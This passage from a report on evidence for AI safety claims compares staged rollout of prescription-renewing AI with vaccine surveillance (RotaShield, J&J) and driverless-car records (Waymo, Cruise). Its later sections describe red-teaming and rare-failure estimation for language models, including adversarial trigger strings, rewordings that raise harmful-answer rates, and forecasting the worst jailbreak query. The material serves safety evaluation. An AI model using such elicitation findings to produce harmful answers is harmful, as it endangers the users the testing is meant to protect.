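Prescription renewals could have a milder version of this problem. If a faulty update took an AI system offline for a weekend, local physicians could probably handle renewals for the 250 patients in a pilot. They might not manage 100,000, especially if clinics had cut staff because the AI was doing the work. Some patients would then go without their medicines, even though the same fault would have done no harm in the pilot.

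A small pilot can still measure some of the factors that contribute to a crash or a shortage. Researchers could check how often copies of the trading model make the same decision on the same news, or how long a clinic takes to clear a backlog of renewals. To estimate the chance of a crash or a shortage from those measurements, they would need a model of the whole market or health system, and the pilot cannot confirm that this larger model is right.

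### The weakest-evidence rule

Singh and colleagues propose a rule to stop strong evidence of one kind from hiding a lack of another. Reviewers first write down the claim they want to make about a product. They then choose, from a list of fifteen kinds of evidence, every kind without which the claim would fail. The list includes how closely the test matches real conditions, whether the records would reveal a failure, and whether anyone simulated attacks. Reviewers grade each kind as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and treat unclear evidence as absent. The claim can be no stronger than the lowest of these grades:

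strength of the claim ≤ minimum grade among the necessary kinds of evidence.

One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that completes tasks on imitation websites. The tests may earn strong grades for complete records and repeatability. But the claim that the agent can safely use people's real accounts also needs evidence that its permissions would limit what it can do there. The tests provide none, so the grade for that claim is "absent", however many tasks the agent completes. The evidence may still support a narrower claim, that the agent can do these tasks with these tools.

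Suppose Utah officials want to claim that Doctronic's system can safely renew prescriptions for 100,000 patients without a physician's prior approval. Comparisons with physicians might earn a moderate grade. But if nobody had tried to deceive the pilot system itself, there would be no evidence about hostile users. Reviewing another 1,250 cooperative patients would not strengthen the claim, but spending a few weeks trying to deceive the system might.

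The rule has limits, most of which Singh and colleagues acknowledge. It gives no probability of failure, and strong grades do not prove that a product is safe. Both the grades and the choice of which kinds of evidence are necessary depend on judgment. Singh and colleagues forbid reviewers to drop a kind of evidence because its grade is inconvenient, but a determined reviewer could find another excuse. The rule is most useful for deciding what to test next.

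A separate safeguard can change what evidence is needed. If ordinary software blocks every drug outside an approved list, the claim that the system can't prescribe an opioid depends almost entirely on that software rather than the AI. Engineers can test the software by conventional means, as they can the subsystem that stops a driverless car.

### When old evidence still counts

Repeating a whole trial after every update would be wasteful, and it could be dangerous if it delayed a repair. For small updates, developers can use regression tests, which run earlier cases through the new version and compare the results. If the new version makes the same decisions on all 1,250 cases that physicians reviewed, the clean record counts nearly as much for the new version, as long as the developer did not use those cases to build the update.

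If the developer did use them, other stored requests can help. The new version can fail only where the old version failed or where the two versions differ, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of decisions that changed.

Suppose the bound for the old version is 0.24%, and the new version makes the same decisions as the old one on 30,000 other requests. By the rule of three, the share of changed decisions is at most about 0.01%, and adding this to the old bound gives 0.25% for the new version. Confidence falls from 95% to at least 90%, because either bound could be wrong. The comparison only has to show whether each decision changed, not whether it was correct, so it avoids much of the checking that makes large tests expensive. If any decisions do change, physicians can review them.

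Chatbots are harder to compare because two safe answers may use different words. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes testing how a new model continues real conversations from which identifying details have been removed. These conversations are more varied than most tests and should be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

Regulators rarely have access to such records. Researchers at OpenAI examined whether about 100,000 public conversations could substitute for them. For five models, they compared the rate of misbehavior in those conversations to estimates from the company's private data. They cautioned that people now use AI differently, so older conversations may not show current failures.

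Old cases also can't test a use they don't include. If Doctronic updated the software that reads labels and its decisions on 30,000 stored renewals stayed the same, officials could reasonably keep most of the earlier evidence. If it added injectable drugs, as its co-founder hopes to do, none of the stored renewals would involve one, so the trial of those drugs would have to start with no earlier evidence.

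## What did staged approval of medicines and driverless cars reveal, and when?

American regulators have widened access to new medicines in stages since the 1960s, and California has let companies test driverless cars under permits since 2014. In both fields, the early stages mostly missed the rare harms. How soon officials detected them later depended on what they could count, how unusual the injury looked and whether the company told them what had happened.

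### How drug trials widen

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand patients. Vaccine trials are often larger, because most participants would not have caught the disease even without the vaccine.

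Researchers usually choose the number of patients in a drug trial to measure the benefit, not to find the rarest harm. If 3,000 patients take a drug before approval, a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing at least once. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may react differently. So rare reactions are usually found after approval, when a far larger and more varied group takes the drug.

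Regulators plan for this with post-market surveillance, the collection of safety data after a product is in general use. They can require the manufacturer to run a further (phase 4) study, and they also collect reports from the public. Reports about vaccines in the United States go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Manufacturers must pass on every report they receive, while doctors and families are encouraged to send their own.

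### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In the late 1990s it put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed about 20 of them. Worldwide, it killed an estimated 600,000 a year. On 31 August 1998 the FDA licensed the first rotavirus vaccine in the United States, Wyeth's RotaShield. Wyeth withdrew it in October 1999 because it gave roughly one infant in 10,000 intussusception, a blockage that occurs when one section of the bowel slides inside the next.

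The trials had contained a hint of this. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 others, across 27 trials of several candidate vaccines. The rates were about 5.0 and 2.2 cases per 10,000, respectively. A State of Oregon bulletin gives a *p*-value of 0.67, which means that if the vaccines had no effect on the risk, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about two times in three.

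If the vaccine caused one extra case per 10,000 infants, the trials had about a 63% chance of including at least one such case. But they were much too small to show that the vaccine was the cause. If the condition affected two in 10,000 unvaccinated infants and three in 10,000 vaccinated infants, researchers would have needed about 390,000 infants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

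The hint may have been partly luck, because all five cases followed a second or third dose, whereas later studies found the greatest risk after the first dose and no added risk after the third. It was still valuable because people acted on it. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the condition was listed on the vaccine's label as a possible side effect, and a search term for it was added to VAERS. The FDA also made Wyeth fund a phase 4 study as a condition of the licence.

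The first baby in the early VAERS reports fell ill on 21 November 1998. By early July 1999 there were 15 reports. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month, compared them with the number to expect by coincidence. Babies had received about 1.5 million doses, so the week after each dose added up to about 29,000 infant-years. Before the vaccine, hospitals in New York admitted 51 infants with the condition per 100,000 infant-years. The expected number of coincidental cases within a week of a dose was therefore

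29,000 × 51/100,000 ≈ 15.

VAERS had received 11 such cases among babies vaccinated in that period, so on a simple count there was no excess at all.

But VAERS misses about half of cases, according to Iskander, Haber and colleagues (2004) in *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, which would mean 22 cases instead of 11. The pattern was also unusual, because VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception involving other vaccines in the previous eight years, and most of the new cases came after the first dose and within a week of a dose.

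Officials then turned to Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, a healthcare group that held both vaccination and hospital records for the same children. The rate there in the week after a dose was 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years, based on one baby, compared with 45 among children who had never had the vaccine. After adjustment for age, the relative risk was 5.7, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after a dose was similar, at 292, based on three babies.

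CDC said that none of this was conclusive, but on 16 July 1999 it recommended postponing vaccination until November. This was a good decision on weak evidence. It was easier to make because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm and better data would arrive before the season began.

Two studies with better data confirmed the danger. The first, of 429 infants with the condition and 1,763 without it, found that vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop it three to seven days after the first dose. The second, of 463,277 children in managed care organisations, found that they were 30 times as likely. The studies implied one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants.

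Linked vaccination and illness records revealed a risk from RotaShield that total hospital admissions did not show. The federal health research agency AHRQ describes a study that compared total admissions for intussusception in ten states before and during the RotaShield period. About 28% of infants in those states had received the vaccine, yet admissions were 4% lower than before, or ten fewer cases. The researchers took this to suggest a negligible risk. Studies that matched each child's vaccination date to the date of illness found a large short-term risk.

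Detection took almost seven months, measured from the first illness to CDC's warning to its vaccine advisers on 17 June, and the response took another month. All 15 babies in the July report recovered, although eight needed surgery. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August, some of which were bound to be coincidences.

### What a much larger trial bought

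Two successor vaccines, Merck's RotaTeq and GSK's Rotarix, went through far larger safety trials. Merck's trial, the subject of *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, enrolled about 70,000 infants, nearly five times as many as all the earlier trials together. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* states that trials of this size should have revealed a risk like RotaShield's, which it puts at between one in 4,000 and one in 10,000. Neither trial found an association between vaccination and intussusception.

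About 35,000 of the infants in Merck's trial received the vaccine. If it had caused one extra case per 4,000 infants, there would have been about nine extra cases, which would have been hard to overlook. At one in 10,000, there would have been only three or four, and to detect the risk researchers would probably have needed those cases to cluster in the days after a dose, as RotaShield's did. Even zero cases among the 35,000 infants would not have ruled out a rate of about one in 12,000.

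A smaller risk appeared after approval. *Childhood Intussusception* reports one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants with either vaccine in some countries, and *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* gives a range of about one to six. At one extra case per 100,000, Merck's trial had about a 30% chance of including even one extra case. The larger trials ruled out a repeat of the known disaster but left rarer harms for post-market surveillance to detect.

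The extra assurance took time. *Rotavirus Vaccines* notes that it took eight more years of research before new vaccines were licensed, though not all of that was due to the size of the trials. In the United States, where rotavirus killed about 20 children a year, the wait was easy to defend. In countries where it killed tens of thousands, even a vaccine with RotaShield's risk might have saved many more children than it harmed.

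India instead licensed its own vaccine, Rotavac, in 2014 after trials that were too small to assess this risk. Researchers then monitored the risk during the rollout in three states and found no increase within 21 days of any dose. This approach exposes more children to a vaccine before its risk is known, but it also protects more of them from rotavirus in the meantime.

### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

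The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021, after a trial of about 44,000 people, half of whom received it. On 13 April federal officials recommended pausing its use. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reported that six recipients had developed a rare and severe blood clot in the brain, after more than 6.8 million doses had been given.

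Six cases in 6.8 million is about one in 1.1 million. At that rate, there was about a 2% chance that at least one of the 22,000 people who received the vaccine in the trial would develop this kind of clot. One of them, a 25-year-old man, did, and the company paused the trial in October 2020 to investigate. It found no clear evidence that the vaccine was responsible and resumed the trial. A trial can therefore contain the first case of a rare harm without anyone being able to recognise it.

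By April the injury was recognisable because it was so unusual. The patients had severe clots together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. All six were women aged 18 to 48, and their symptoms began six to 13 days after vaccination. American officials also knew what to look for because, a week earlier, European regulators had linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way.

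Six extra heart attacks among 6.8 million vaccinated people would almost certainly have gone unnoticed. Even if the vaccine were harmless, that many people would have nearly 50 sudden cardiac deaths within a week, at the rate for men in Beijing used earlier to estimate coincidences. An injury's background rate can matter more than its severity when officials are trying to detect it early.

The pause also protected patients whom the vaccine had already injured. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous in these cases, so Schuchat and Marks wanted doctors to know about the condition before they saw a patient with it. Officials lifted the pause after ten days and added a warning.

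In both vaccine cases, officials knew roughly how many doses people had received and how often the injury occurred without the vaccine. The injury followed soon after the dose, doctors had somewhere to report it, and a public recommendation stopped most use within days. Iskander and colleagues stress how much detection depended on the harm's frequency and onset. RotaShield's injury rate was about one in 10,000 doses, while the oral polio vaccine caused paralysis in one in 750,000 to 1.2 million. They add that conditions with a slow or gradual onset are harder to assess. Analysts who check incoming data every week also need sequential tests, which account for the repeated looks.

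### How far driverless cars have to drive

Driverless cars leave much better records than vaccines, but their worst outcome is rarer per unit of use. Under Kalra and Paddock's test, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers on deaths, but only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that they match them on injuries.

Showing that the cars are better takes longer. If human drivers have a death rate *λ*₀ per mile and driverless cars have a lower rate *λ*₁, then for 95% confidence and 80% power,

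miles needed = *λ*₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ*₀ − *λ*₁)]².

Showing that driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles of driving if safety is measured by deaths, or 161 million if it is measured by injuries. If the cars were only 5% safer, showing it by deaths would take 215 billion miles. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

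In 2016 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes over that distance with the number expected from human drivers in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the reductions it reports.

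| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but there is enough data to judge the reduction. Even if Waymo had been lucky and its true average over that distance were nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

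Clear evidence on injuries of any severity came much earlier than clear evidence on serious injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury after 7.1 million miles. Kalra and Paddock arrived at 161 million miles by assuming that the cars would be only slightly better than human drivers, and a large difference can be detected in far fewer miles. By 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues could compare eleven types of crash separately.

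An average can also hide weaknesses in particular conditions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* mentions another study in which driverless systems had fewer accidents in most matched situations, but about five times as many at dawn or dusk and twice as many when turning.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, has checked Waymo's record independently. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though on a small sample. IIHS researchers classified the crashes themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage.

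### Can anyone judge deaths yet?

Waymo has now driven almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but this doesn't settle the question of deaths, because their figure requires a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. Neither description suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but crash rates for human drivers normally count such cases too.

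At the 2013 national rate, American drivers would have about three deaths over 271 million miles. With so few expected deaths, a true halving of the rate would be very hard to tell from luck. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not report them separately.

The serious-injury figures indirectly make a very high death rate look unlikely. They include deaths, so if Waymo had about three such crashes in total, at most three were fatal. Even if all three were, its death rate would be close to the national average. This comparison is rough because some police reports were unavailable and Waymo's benchmarks cover city streets but not freeways. Nobody has yet shown how much lower than average Waymo's death rate is.

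If the cars really halved the death rate, an exact version of Kalra and Paddock's calculation would require about 1.8 billion miles of driving. At the pace of early 2026, roughly 16 million miles a month, Waymo would reach that total in about eight years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

By then the software will have changed many times. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, including those from old versions, and says that separating them by version would reduce statistical power. This is true, and it limits what anyone can know about the newest version. Human drivers would have three or four crashes with a serious injury in 16 million miles. A version that drove that far in one month without any such crash would only just count as significantly safer than people.

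RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) anticipated this situation, saying that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were on the roads. It also warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry, and much the same thing later happened to one company.

### California's stages and Cruise

California approved driverless cars in stages, through two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and general deployment. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport, issued further permits to carry passengers and then to charge them. At each stage, the agencies could limit when, where, how fast and in what weather the cars drove. Companies that tested on public roads had to report any crash that caused injury or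 property damage.

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars kept getting in the way of emergency crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet in the city at the request of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

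On the evening of 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

According to the Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise met department officials the next day and showed them a video that ended before the dragging. The department learned about the rest from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise at first insisted it had shown the whole video. It later hired a law firm, which concluded that staff had tried to do so, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted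 the video and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators.

Staged approval did reveal some problems. Cars stopped in the road or blocked fire engines often enough for the city to complain before the August vote, and the smaller fleet reduced the number of people exposed. The commission had this evidence from the experiment, but it decided that the problem was tolerable and widened permission.

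The dragging was a different kind of fault. When Cruise recalled the software that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by the time it stopped, which at those rates gave a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such crash. A clean record up to August would therefore have provided very little evidence about this fault. The cars were also already driving in the city before the vote, so the crash can't be blamed simply on the wider permit.

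A test could have found the fault with less harm than driving did. The sequence of events on the road was rare, but an engineer who thought of it could have staged it with a dummy or in a simulation. After the crash, the cause was easy to establish because the car had recorded everything. Detection took eleven days, mostly because of information the company left out, compared with almost seven months for RotaShield. The response took another eleven days.

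Even now, nobody outside Cruise can say how its overall crash rate compared with Waymo's. The IIHS researchers counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but they couldn't calculate a rate without mileage, which federal rules do not require companies to report and Cruise had not supplied. They also had to sort 736 crashes from all companies by reading the descriptions. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

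Near misses can give a regulator more time. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, in Atlanta and Austin. No collision had been reported when Waymo recalled the software in December 2025, so the warning came before any child was hurt. Recalling software is quick, but someone still has to check that the new version works. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix* reports that the federal road safety regulator reopened the matter on 6 November 2026, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix was supposed to be in place.

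### How much of this carries over to general-purpose AI?

Officials could estimate RotaShield's risk because they knew roughly how many doses babies had received, and each dose was a similar exposure. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot knows how many conversations people have with it, but outsiders usually don't. Even the total is of limited use, because most conversations carry no risk of a fatal medical error. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns the dose of a medicine, a billion conversations contain a million relevant exposures, and somebody has to identify them before calculating a rate.

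Even for driverless cars, whose use can be measured simply in miles, there is no reliable national total. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates American mileage by dividing Waymo's mileage by its likely market share. The available estimates of that share, 49% and 68%, give totals of about 350 million and 250 million miles up to the end of 2025. The paper also estimates that incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while mileage more than tripled. The number of incidents therefore almost doubled, and a regulator who saw only that number would think the cars were getting more dangerous.

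Incident counts and mileage can also come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but warns that the miles are all from California while the incidents are from several jurisdictions and include near misses. Databases of chatbot incidents have a worse problem, because they often include no measure of how much the chatbots are used.

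Establishing the cause is probably the hardest part. A driverless car records its crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined reports of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A chatbot's log shows what it told the user but not what the user did next. If a man stops taking his heart medicine after a conversation and dies a month later, his doctor may never learn of the conversation. His death would also look like thousands of others from heart disease, which makes it much more like the six unnoticed heart attacks than the six strange clots.

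A narrow medical product is easier to monitor than a chatbot that answers anything. Each prescription that Doctronic renews in Utah has a date, a drug and a patient, so officials could in principle link renewals to hospital records, as Kaiser did with vaccinations. They could then count how many patients on blood thinners bled after a renewal and compare them with similar patients whose doctors renewed the prescription.

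RotaShield also did not change between November 1998 and June 1999, so reports from those months could be combined as evidence about one product. Reports about a chatbot are often split between versions. Waymo has a similar problem, but each of its versions does one job in a limited set of cities.

Some AI products are easier to withdraw than medicines or driverless cars, which is their one clear advantage. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user within hours, without tracing boxes or vehicles, if it is willing or a regulator has the power to make it. It cannot do this once people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Those copies run on machines the developer does not control, so an effective recall may be impossible. Regulators who want to keep such a model out of use because of a severe fault have to find the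 fault before release.

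## Can rare failures be estimated without waiting for them?

To find a rare failure before release, testers can try to cause it deliberately, test dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, extrapolate from near misses, or count the minor events that tend to precede a severe one. These methods need far fewer observations than waiting for the failure to appear in use, but they rely on assumptions in place of the missing observations, and some of those assumptions are easier to check than others.

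### What a successful attack shows

Adversarial testing, often called red teaming, means trying to make a system fail. One success disproves any claim that the system never fails in that way, and it shows engineers what to repair. But this testing doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, because testers choose inputs that are likely to cause failures.

Suppose testers get a dangerous answer from each of two chatbots. The first gives it whenever someone asks about two particular medicines together, which one user in 5,000 does. The second gives it only after a string of 40 apparently random characters, which nobody would type by accident. Each test report records one successful attack, but only the first chatbot endangers ordinary customers, unless somebody publishes the string.

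*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compares two ways of predicting whether various kinds of misbehaviour will become more or less common with a new model. OpenAI's researchers tested real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and also replayed an ordinary sample of conversations. When the true rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the ordinary sample did so 92% of the time.

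A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an automated search can look in the wrong place or stop before it reaches the worst input. It can also find failures too rare to matter in practice. A failure's frequency matters less if the product will face hostile users, because they can repeat any input that causes it.

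### Testing dangerous cases more often

Testers can get a rate from deliberately difficult cases if they know how common those cases are in real use. In importance sampling, they test dangerous cases more often than these occur and then give each one less weight in the result. If a case *x* makes up a share *p*(*x*) of real use and a share *q*(*x*) of the tests, then

estimated failure rate = average over all tests of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*),

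where *f*(*x*) is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 patients who request a renewal has a new kidney disease that the dispensing record doesn't show. The AI makes a severe error for 5% of these patients and for nobody else, so its overall rate is 1 in 20,000. A trial of 1,250 patients would have only a 6% chance of including such an error. Testers instead prepare 1,000 cases, half of them with hidden kidney disease, and see about 25 severe errors. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of an error, so the estimated rate is

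25 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

Testers who sampled patients at random would need about 500,000 of them to find as many errors.

This estimate is less certain than one based on 25 errors would usually be. The testers found no severe errors in the 500 cases without kidney disease, but by the rule of three, the severe error rate among such patients could still be as high as 0.6%, more than 100 times the overall estimate. A single severe error in those 500 cases would have raised the overall estimate about fortyfold. And if hidden kidney disease is five times as common as the testers assumed, their estimate is five times too low. Importance sampling is therefore good at measuring a danger that testers already suspect, but it cannot rule out others.

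Engineers have used the technique to speed up tests of driverless cars. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, a team that included Shuo Feng trained simulated vehicles on dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light, and discarded the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected. In 2023 the team reported testing a real automated vehicle on a track, surrounded by simulated traffic. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as simulating ordinary driving. The same speed-up would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000, if the simulated traffic were realistic enough to predict deaths.

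*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent assessors use this approach before companies deploy self-driving cars widely. The first part of the test resembles a driving licence exam, with set situations such as another car cutting in. The second part simulates normal traffic with extra dangerous manoeuvres and reweights the results to estimate a crash rate. Assessors would not need to see the car's software, so a regulator could run the test without relying on the company's analysis.

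Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90% of driverless car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason not to fill a test with freak events. But the figure covers crashes in general, and the worst ones may differ. For example, the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian only after another driver had knocked her into its path.

Unrealistic simulations are a more basic problem. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes that simulators often leave out how drivers brake or swerve when they see a crash coming, which makes the simulated collisions too aggressive. Reweighting corrects for how often testers staged a situation, but not for unrealistic driver behavior.

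### Rare answers from language models

For a language model, it is harder to list the dangerous inputs and say how common they are. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) therefore started with models of one to four layers, small enough that they could measure the true failure rates by brute force. They looked for words or word fragments that a model would produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input to find the true rates. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

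Importance sampling, which involved searching for inputs that made the target word more likely and reweighting the results, was the most accurate method. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to the model's internal values was less accurate, though still better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling depends on finding at least one input that triggers the output.

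If the search finds no examples of a rare output, the estimated probability is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this as a frequent problem for the rarest outputs. Its alternative method works on the model's internal values and approaches the rare output in stages. This method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily. A regulator worried about deaths might reasonably prefer the older method, and should take an estimate of zero to mean only that the search found nothing.

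*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to more capable models, using school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed. The errors were concentrated in particular inputs. In one problem about coloured balls, about 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction was 2/7. By sampling such inputs more often, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs to estimate the failure rate than with random sampling. They also found that models with over 99.9% accuracy could differ by a factor of 2.4 in how often they failed.

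However, they left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to study. Their method uses the failures already found to guide the search for more, so it works less well for a regulator whose trial has found no failures.

A model can also give different answers to the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several small models on 313 harmful requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

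To avoid running a model 10,000 times, Angell and colleagues altered its internal activity to make it less safe. They sampled answers from the altered model and counted an answer less if the alteration had made it more likely. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so a regulator could not use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

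Rewording a request can change the rate of harmful answers far more than any error in estimating that rate. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated that it would answer harmfully about once in eight million attempts. For a reworded version with much the same meaning, the estimate was 28%. A regulator therefore needs estimates for many wordings, and some way of predicting the worst wording among those not tested.

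### Extrapolating to the worst query

Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures from the small chance that a model will comply with a request it usually refuses. If that chance rises in a regular way among the most dangerous queries in a test, they may be able to predict how high it will be for the most dangerous query in a much larger deployment.

The tester first runs each of *m* queries many times and records the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. This share estimates the query's elicitation probability, *p*. The tester then converts each probability to a score,

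*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. A higher score means a more dangerous query.

Next, the tester ranks the scores. If *S* is the share of all queries with a score above *ψ*, then *S* is roughly *i*/(*m* + 1) at the *i*-th highest score. The tester plots log *S* against *ψ* for the ten highest scores and fits a straight line:

log *S* = *aψ* + *b*.

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the highest values in large samples follow the Gumbel distribution, and log *S* then falls in a nearly straight line.

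In a deployment of *n* queries, the worst one should have a score near *Q*, the level that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*,

−log *n* = *aQ* + *b*,

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The tester then turns the score back into a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)). Jones and colleagues' printed equation has the wrong sign for *b*. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

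Suppose a test of 1,000 queries produces a line with *a* = −8 and *b* = −22.4. For 100,000 queries, log *n* is 11.5, so *Q* is about −1.36 and *p* is about 2%. (The misprinted equation would give 99%.) The same line gives these values for other deployments:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
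| 1 million | 5% |

The worst query in the test produced the dangerous answer about once in 1,000 attempts. Among 100,000 queries, the worst would produce it about once in 50 attempts, so a user who repeated that query 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting the answer.

Measuring a probability as low as 0.1% by repeated sampling takes thousands of runs for every query. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability that the model would write one specific dangerous sentence, which takes a single run. This method misses answers that give the same information in different words. They used repeated sampling only in a smaller experiment, with 100 to 500 answers per query.

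### How good are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

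The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or a factor of about 250, for the simpler method. Forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of each before safety training. They date from 2024 and are several generations old. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, which could easily stop being true if the product's users changed.

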